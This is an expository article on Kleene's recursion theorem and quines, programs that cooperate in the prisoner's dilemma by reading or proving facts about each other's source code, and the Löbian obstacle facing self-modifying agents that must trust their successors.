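# Kleene's recursion theorem, quines and agents that read each other's source code

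## Programs that know their own source code and compare it with another's

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are as follows, with Row's first in each cell.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns 1 more by defecting (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), and the same is true for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, many people take the game to show that what is rational for each player can conflict with what is rational for the group. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can keep both cooperating,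 but a single game has no later rounds in which to punish.

Since the 1980s economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied a version of the game in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's text as input and then chooses C or D. Open-source game theory is the study of how such programs behave. The game is still played only once, and D still gives a payoff one higher than C against any fixed action. But the opponent's action may now depend on the text a player submits, so a program can reward some texts and punish others. The simplest program of this kind cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. It needs its own text to make the comparison, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have it.

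### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene published his recursion theorem in 1938, in a short paper on notations for infinite ordinal numbers. Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that the statement and complete proof take up two lines of that paper. Kleene proved that for every computable function f(x, y) there is a program e that, on any input y, computes f(e, y). If we think of f as a task whose first input is a program text, then some program carries out the task with its own text as that input.

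The proof needs one tool. Write S(p, q) for the program that, on input y, runs program p on the pair (q, y). Getting from p and q to S(p, q) takes only text editing: add a line at the top of p that sets the first input to q. So S is itself computable, a fact that logicians call the s-m-n theorem. Now take any computable f. The function that sends (t, y) to f(S(t, t), y) is computable too, since S and f are, and so some program e₀ computes it. Let e be S(e₀, e₀). Then:

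```
e on y  =  S(e₀, e₀) on y
        =  e₀ on (e₀, y)         (definition of S)
        =  f(S(e₀, e₀), y)       (choice of e₀)
        =  f(e, y)
```

That is the whole proof, and many people find it too short to be satisfying. Moschovakis says that when students once asked Kleene how he had found it, he answered that he just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property.

The program e contains e₀ and a rule for rebuilding all of e from e₀. It cannot contain a full copy of its own text with other code around it, because the copy would then be shorter than the text. Fenner (2024) explains in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, does not start with its own description on its tape and computes that description in the first part of its run.

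If the task is simply "print the first input", the theorem yields a program that prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs quines in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in a single line of Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

In the final `s % s`, the string s serves as both instructions and data. The s on the left of the percent sign is a template that fixes what to print, with `%r` marking a gap. The s on the right is data, which Python copies into the gap inside quotation marks without interpreting it. (The doubled percent sign in the template prints as a single one.) In the proof, S(e₀, e₀) is likewise a template filled with itself. John von Neumann had found the same arrangement in the late 1940s, in his design for a self-reproducing automaton. The machine follows a stored description to build its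 offspring, then copies the description, uninterpreted, into the offspring. In the 2024 study *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let random short programs overwrite one another in a simulated pool, and self-replicating programs arose although nobody had written one.

Sentences of arithmetic allow the same construction. Formulas, programs and proofs can all have code numbers, so Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, can express statements about them. By the diagonal lemma, for any property ψ that a formula of PA can express, there is a sentence φ such that PA proves that φ holds if and only if the code number of φ has property ψ. So φ in effect ascribes ψ to itself. If ψ is the property of having no proof in PA, φ is Gödel's unprovable sentence. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014)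 treats the lemma and Kleene's theorem as counterparts and uses the word "quining" for both.

### Having the code without being able to predict the behaviour

A program cannot in general work out what it or its opponent will do, even if it has the source code of both. Suppose there were a universal predictor that takes any program and any input, always halts, and correctly reports whether the program will play C or D. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on that text and the current input, and plays the opposite of what the predictor reports. The predictor is therefore wrong about this program. Fenner uses the same argument to show that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine accepts the input.

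The argument rules out only a predictor that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to predict, such as DefectBot, which plays D whatever it reads. Running a program does not always reveal what it will do. One of Fenner's exercises concerns a machine that, on any input, only runs itself on that same input, so it never finishes. Similarly, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, observes that two programs fall into an infinite regress if each simulates the other before picking the best reply. Howard instead proposed a program that looks only at the opponent's text and does not try to predict what the opponent will do.

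### The program game and CliqueBot

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) generalized the setting to any ordinary game. In the corresponding program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The players receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, a pair of programs such that neither player gains by switching alone to another program. The rules must also deal with programs that never halt. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts, while Howard suggests a time limit.

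Two programs that always halt, each computing its reply from the other's fixed text, produce exactly one outcome. Commitments that respond to the other player's action may not, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) show in *A commitment folk theorem*. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome is consistent with them.

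Wärneryd (2009) raises a more basic worry in *Observable Strategies*, that a game in which players observe each other's complete strategies seems to be logically impossible. A strategy would be a rule that assigns an action to every possible strategy of the opponent, and the set of strategies would have to contain all such rules, which no set can do. Take the rule that answers each strategy s with an action different from the one s plays against itself. This rule differs from every s in the set in its answer to s, so it is not in the set. Program games avoid this problem because they admit only rules that someone can write as a program. A program could try to implement the rule above by running the opponent against itself and choosing a different action, but given its own source code, it would call itself forever. A game that admits only programs that always return an action therefore excludes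 it.

The program that cooperates only with its own copies has had several names, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. With the quine trick it fits on one (long) line of Python, where `me` is the program's own text and `act` is its reply to the text `other`:

```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; act = lambda other: "C" if other == me else "D"'; me = s % s; act = lambda other: "C" if other == me else "D"
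```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, Column's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so Row gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. The same holds for Column by symmetry, so neither player gains by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium. This argument covers infinitely many alternative programs without examining the code of any of them, because CliqueBot defects against all of them.

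Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects. Letting programs read each other's source code adds a cooperative equilibrium but does not remove the one in which both defect.

### McAfee, Howard and Binmore

Preston McAfee was the first to describe a program of this type, in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard arrived at it independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to go to print. Howard was trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision. Rapoport concluded that each player is really choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and should cooperate. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument!" and replaced the assumption of shared rationality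 with the more definite assumption that each player has a listing of the other's program.

Howard's version of CliqueBot, MIRROR, is a BASIC program of 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions and the next 18 repeat them as data, much as in the Python quine. Howard then imagined a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. His payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one side defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Each program that always defects scores 9 points, and each MIRROR program scores 13.

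Howard pointed out that the two programs could compare only the subroutine they use for the prisoner's dilemma and differ in everything else. This was his answer to the objection that two copies of a program are one player, so that no dilemma remains. He also noted that one can write two different programs, each of which recognises the other and cooperates with it but does not cooperate with a copy of itself.

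Howard credited Ken Binmore with the idea of players who recognise each other's type. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore suggested that play could begin with the players exchanging their Gödel numbers, the code numbers of their programs. He wanted a theory of rational players who can cope with opponents unlike themselves and exploit bad play. But he did not think that the exchange made cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rational. Barasz and colleagues quote the essay and remark on his rejection of this idea.

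CliqueBot does not refute Binmore on the original game, where D still beats C against any given action, whatever anyone has read. The equilibrium belongs to a different game, in which players choose texts and cannot change them afterwards. If Row could swap in a DefectBot while Column's CliqueBot stayed committed to C, Row would gain. The result's importance therefore depends on whether players can bind themselves to a rule and prove to others which rule it is. Wärneryd doubts that people can, because a defector who displayed the outward mark of a cooperator would do better than the real cooperators. Programs are better placed because in Howard's model the identifying mark is the program itself, and a defector cannot copy the whole program and still defect.

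### Which payoffs programs can reach

Tennenholtz rediscovered the same program in 2004 and added the equilibrium concept and a theorem about games in general. Game theorists call the theorem a folk theorem, after a family of results on repeated games that describe the same kind of payoffs.

A player's minmax payoff is the most the player can get when the opponent chooses the mixture of actions that makes this maximum as low as possible. In the dilemma above it is 0, because a player can get no more than that when the opponent defects. By Tennenholtz's theorem, a pair of payoffs in a two-player game is the payoff of some program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least their minmax payoff.

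The proof generalises CliqueBot. The players agree on a mixture of actions for each of them, and both submit the same program text. The text lists the agreed mixtures and, for each player, a punishment mixture that holds the other down to the minmax payoff. If the opponent's text is identical, the program plays its owner's agreed mixture. If the text differs in any way, it plays its owner's punishment mixture. A player who deviates therefore gets at most the minmax payoff, which is no more than they would get under the agreement. Conversely, a player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays a mixture that guarantees the minmax payoff, so no equilibrium can give a player less.

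The agreement does not have to be fair. Suppose Row cooperates with probability ½ and Column cooperates with certainty. Row expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, and Column expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. Column would much prefer mutual cooperation, which yields 2. But if Row has submitted the program that enforces this deal, that program defects with certainty whenever Column submits any other text, which leaves Column with at most 0. The theorem establishes which outcomes programs can sustain but does not predict which one the players will reach.

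Requiring programs to randomise independently does not restrict the average payoffs they can achieve in this dilemma, because independent mixtures already produce every possible average of the four outcomes. In other games it does. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other player gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. Programs that randomise separately cannot reproduce this, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes neither will. If each fights with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = ⅝.

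Kalai and colleagues close this gap by changing who randomises and when. Tennenholtz's programs read each other and then return probabilities, and each side randomises separately. He also considers only equilibria in which each player picks a program with certainty. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the players randomise when they choose what to submit, and the programs, which they call commitment devices, do not randomise. Each player submits a description of a joint lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions agree, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select the lottery's outcome. In the fighting game, a fractional part below ½ could mean that Row fights and Column relinquishes, and a larger one the reverse. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback, which here is to fight.

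In equilibrium both players draw their numbers uniformly at random. The remainder is then uniform even if one player switches to a different number, so neither can bias the lottery. A player who submits a different lottery triggers the fallback and gets at most 2 instead of 5. The players can therefore reach any average of a two-player game's outcomes that gives each at least the minmax payoff, and each can still play the original game without a commitment. This requires a tighter restriction on what players may submit. Every device must follow the same format, which rules out a program that reads the opponent's number and chooses its own in response.

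### Why comparing source code is fragile

All of Tennenholtz's equilibria depend on both players submitting the same text, character for character. If one player adds a space or a comment to CliqueBot, both programs detect a difference and defect. The players then get 0 each, even though both wanted to cooperate and wrote correct programs to do so. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of his own BASIC program, with a matching change in the data, creates a new type that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

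Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a program text. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that parties are unlikely to sign the same contract without communication and fairly likely to with it. Another fix is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents, though somebody must then make sure that every program on the list would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the relevant reasoning outside the program. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* extends Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies.

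Comparing programs by what they do would avoid depending on how they are written, but no program can do this for every opponent. Suppose that a tester could always tell whether two programs behave alike. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own source code and asks the tester whether it behaves like DefectBot, which always defects. If the answer is yes, the program always cooperates, and if the answer is no, it always defects, so the tester is wrong either way. A program can still predict what many particular opponents will do, either by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, as FairBot does, or by simulating the opponent in a way that avoids an infinite regress.

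## Programs that cooperate by proving what the other will do

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. A proof in PA is a finite text that a computer can check line by line, so a program can search for one by checking all texts in order of length. For now, suppose that FairBot can search all of them and can tell when none is the proof it needs. No real program can do this, and a later part of this section limits the search. Suppose also that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when a proof guarantees that the opponent does too.

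CooperateBot, which always plays C, provably cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot never cooperates, so no proof exists and FairBot defects. The outcome is much less clear when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit this rule. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate.

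### Löb's theorem

The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence stating that φ has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ"), then PA proves φ. This is surprising because PA is sound, so □φ → φ is true for every φ, yet PA can prove it only when it can prove φ itself.

The proof starts from the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In effect, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". We then assume that PA proves □φ → φ and reason within PA.

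1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ has a proof too, since PA can verify any given proof. From ψ and □ψ together φ follows, so φ has a proof. Hence □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption □φ → φ, and so □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
4. Since ψ has a proof, PA proves □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

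### FairBot against FairBot

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can establish this from FairBot's code alone, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein et al.) credits the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft.

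This version of the argument uses the fact that the two players are the same program. Barasz and colleagues also give one that does not. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Then:

```
□(A and B)  →  □A and □B       (a proof of both is a proof of each)
            →  A and B         (from the two programs' code)
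so PA proves   A and B         (Löb's theorem)
```

This derivation depends only on the two implications, so one FairBot could be written in Python and the other in BASIC, and their spacing and comments could differ. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems include a common core, such as PA, in which the argument can be carried out. CliqueBot would defect in all these cases.

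Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program cannot get the payoff of 3, because that would require FairBot to cooperate with a defector. The best remaining payoff is 2, which the player already has.

### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although it could safely defect and earn 3. PrudentBot corrects this with a second check. It cooperates if and only if it finds both a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it.

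Barasz and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is wrong to exploit CooperateBot. They reply that plenty of things act the same way whatever we do, such as a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, add that in a population, PrudentBots might drive out CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

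The second check needs a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so this amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PrudentBot therefore runs its second check in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot. The first check can stay in PA, where Löb's theorem applies as before, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

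### Modal agents and how to compute a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, programs whose action depends only on whether certain statements about the opponent are provable. The statements may concern how the opponent acts against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. One can write the agent's rule as a formula in which every such statement stands inside a □. Against an opponent X:

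```
FairBot cooperates     ↔  □(X cooperates with FairBot)
PrudentBot cooperates  ↔  □(X cooperates with PrudentBot)
                          and □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot)
```

The condition ¬□⊥ in the last line states that PA is consistent, and it does the work of the extra axiom in PA+1.

A computer can work out the outcome of any match between modal agents without searching for proofs. It uses a method that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which formulas are true or false at "possible worlds". For provability, the worlds form a chain, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □φ is true at a world if and only if φ is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. At each later world, the agents' formulas depend only on what happened at earlier worlds, so the computer can fill in the actions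 one world at a time. The actions stop changing after finitely many steps, and each agent plays the one it settles on.

| Action of the first program named | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at world 0, because every statement of the form □φ is true there. At any later world, □φ is true only if φ is true at all earlier worlds. Both FairBots cooperate at all the earlier worlds, so they cooperate at this one too. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, but DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects from world 1 onward.

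PrudentBot takes one step longer to settle against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so the first check always succeeds. The second check is □(¬□⊥ → CooperateBot defects against DefectBot). CooperateBot never defects, so the conditional inside is true only where □⊥ is true, and the check reduces to □□⊥. This is true at world 0, as is every statement that begins with □. It is true at world 1 because □⊥ is true at world 0. It is false at world 2 and every later world because □⊥ is false at world 1. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward.

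The table also shows why PrudentBot needs the condition ¬□⊥ when it meets FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, but that would be enough to make a plain check □(FairBot defects against DefectBot) fail at every later world. Adding the condition excludes world 0 from the check, because ¬□⊥ is false there.

A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot has to check how its opponent treats a third agent. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. An agent that examines only how its opponent treats it therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

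Barasz and colleagues developed these results at an April 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and two of them wrote a program that computes matches between modal agents. Critch and colleagues say the method is fast enough for tournaments among dozens of agents, which enthusiasts call modal combat. Also in 2013, the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for ordinary programs that could read each other's source code.

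No program can be best against every opponent. For any program X, another program could defect against X and cooperate with everything else. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3. The opponent is contrived, but the problem remains even if only modal agents are allowed. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

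### Proofs of limited length

A program that can be run in practice must stop searching for a proof at some point. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of k symbols on the length of a proof. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. The limit can change the result. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof about DefectBot fits into ten symbols, but with a limit of a billion symbols CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

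Löb's original theorem does not settle what DUPOC(k) does against itself, since the proof it guarantees might have more than k symbols. Andrew Critch published a bounded version in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and write □ with the subscript f(k) for "has a proof of at most f(k) symbols". The limit f(k) must be computable, increase with k and grow at least in proportion to log k. Writing ⊢ for "the system proves", the theorem is:

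```
If        ⊢  for all k > k₁:  □_f(k) p[k] → p[k],
then      ⊢  for all k > k₂:  p[k],     for some number k₂.
```

Suppose the system proves that, for every large enough k, p[k] is true if it has a proof within the limit. Then the system proves p[k] for every large enough k.

To apply this to DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. A proof of p[k] with at most k symbols would make DUPOC(k) cooperate, so the premise holds and DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself once k is large enough. The proof fits within the limit because one proof of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log k symbols.

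Critch and colleagues described this match to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would find no proof and DUPOC would defect. Most expected an infinite regress, in which DUPOC has to prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on, so that no finite text could contain the proof. The actual proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, together with the general fact that DUPOC cooperates if a short enough proof exists, so it does not have to reproduce the search. Critch and colleagues concede that this argument is not very illuminating, and they conjecture that there is a more direct proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole.

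The same theorem, with D in place of C, shows that CUPOD(k) defects against itself for large k. Yet CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC, since it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, and so never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues conclude that human institutions should adopt rules like DUPOC's before they open their inner workings to each other, because under rules like CUPOD's a shared expectation of defection could be self-fulfilling. This lesson is an analogy rather than a result, since the theorem is about agents that can prove statements about their own proofs.

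DUPOC defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is so complicated that no proof of its cooperation fits into k symbols. Programs can still cooperate if they choose partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For q of at least ½ and large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

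### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k). They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, or (D, C). A tempting argument for this is that exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, so it should produce the same match with the players swapped. The two programs would then have to play opposite actions, which leaves (C, D) and (D, C). DUPOC is unexploitable, which rules out (C, D).

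They doubted the argument because swapping C and D in the two programs does not swap them in the proof checker that both use. If the proof system represents C as 0 and D as 1, for instance, a statement about cooperation may have a shorter proof than the mirror-image statement about defection. One program's search could then succeed within k symbols while the other's fails.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, remove this obstacle by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof leaves the axioms of PA unchanged, because they mention neither symbol, and turns the new axiom into its mirror image, which is also an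 axiom. This gives a proof of the mirror-image statement with the same number of symbols. The terms that name programs must also contain the symbols in such a way that exchanging them turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the outcome is (D, C) for every k. This settles the problem for their system, but a system that codes the actions unequally could in principle behave differently.

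Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small trusted program then verifies. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written in about two months by AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. Around 96,000 of the lines are for one step in the proof of the bounded Löb theorem, which limits how long the shortest proof that "φ has a proof of n symbols" can be. Critch had assumed that this length grows in proportion to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

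They also found an error in an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but for large k it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. This is because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect. This also settles another of the ten problems, since DUPOC and DIMCID must then both defect.

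### PrudentBot with a limited search

Critch and colleagues had also asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that makes both of its checks in the same system, with a limit of k symbols for each. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. It is harder to say whether it cooperates with itself, because each copy must prove within k symbols that the other defects against DefectBot, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

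Proofs of this kind can be longer than the search limit. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

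Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate if the second check finds its proof within k symbols, and otherwise both defect. Adding a few lines to that proof would give a proof, about k symbols long, that the system has no contradiction of length up to about k. For every n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to examine. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. Nine of the 78 pairings in their main set of twelve programs, which does not include PrudentBot, depend on the same kind of question.

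## Programs that reason about their own proofs and choices

Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it hard for a program to justify trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. It can also mislead a program that chooses between actions by proving the consequences of each.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program can rewrite its own code or build another program to carry on its work. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. They called these tiling agents because the same design repeats from one generation to the next. Such an agent has a goal G and a proof system, which we can take to be PA. It takes an action a only if it has proved a → G, meaning that if it takes a, the goal is achieved.

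Now the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may meet situations that the first agent cannot foresee, and it may be better at finding proofs. The first agent therefore cannot list the successor's actions and check each one, and needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof of b → G.
2. So if it takes b, then □(b → G).
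3. Whatever has a proof is true, so b → G.
4. The successor takes b, so the goal is achieved.

The first two steps follow from the successor's code, and the last is simple logic. Step 3 needs □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it also proves b → G. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means that the first agent would have to check every possible action itself, which is the work it was trying to hand over to the successor.

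Adding step 3 as an axiom does not help. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system with an axiom stating its own soundness, but that axiom implies the system's consistency. By Gödel's second theorem the system is then inconsistent, so it would prove that any action achieves the goal.

### Weaker successors and the procrastination paradox

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. Each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with the added axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve any more this way. Starting with a higher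 Tₙ allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot prove that a new version using the same theory is consistent. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. A machine with an inconsistent theory might accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one.

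Too much trust is also dangerous. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is achieved, so it waits. Its later selves reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are right. The Löbian obstacle prevents this failure, so a solution to the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

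Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an infinite sequence of sound theories, in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about a limited class of statements. These statements say that a property holds at every time, where a program can check the property at any given time, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". Because the indices now go up, the agent can approve any number of rewrites, but it can trust its successors only about statements of this form, which excludes "the button gets pressed at some time". Fallenstein and Soares also have the agent discount future rewards so that its goal fits this form. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, extends a similar result to environments described by diagrams of cause and effect.

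Another option is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a second agent that is allowed to think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle. They assume that an agent knows every theorem, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. Together with self-referential sentences, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem, so a logic that avoids the theorem must weaken one of these assumptions or restrict self-reference.

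### Trust without proof

An agent might instead settle for high confidence in its later reasoning. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. We can picture the probabilities as market prices, with a share in φ worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Such an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

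Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace □φ → φ with a condition on probabilities. A first attempt is:

```
Pr_now( φ | Pr_later(φ) > p )  ≥  p     (approximately)
```

One possible rule is that if the reasoner learns it will later give φ a probability above p, it should already give φ a probability of at least about p. This rule fails for a sentence χ that amounts to "my later probability for χ will be below p". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for χ will be above p, it can conclude that χ is false and should give χ a probability near 0.

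The problem arises from learning exactly which side of p the later probability falls on. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. They prove that logical inductors have this form of self-trust. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to PA not producing a contradiction within any computable length of time, although PA cannot prove that it will never produce one.

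These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the known bounds on how long they take to hold are poor. A logical inductor also does not make decisions.

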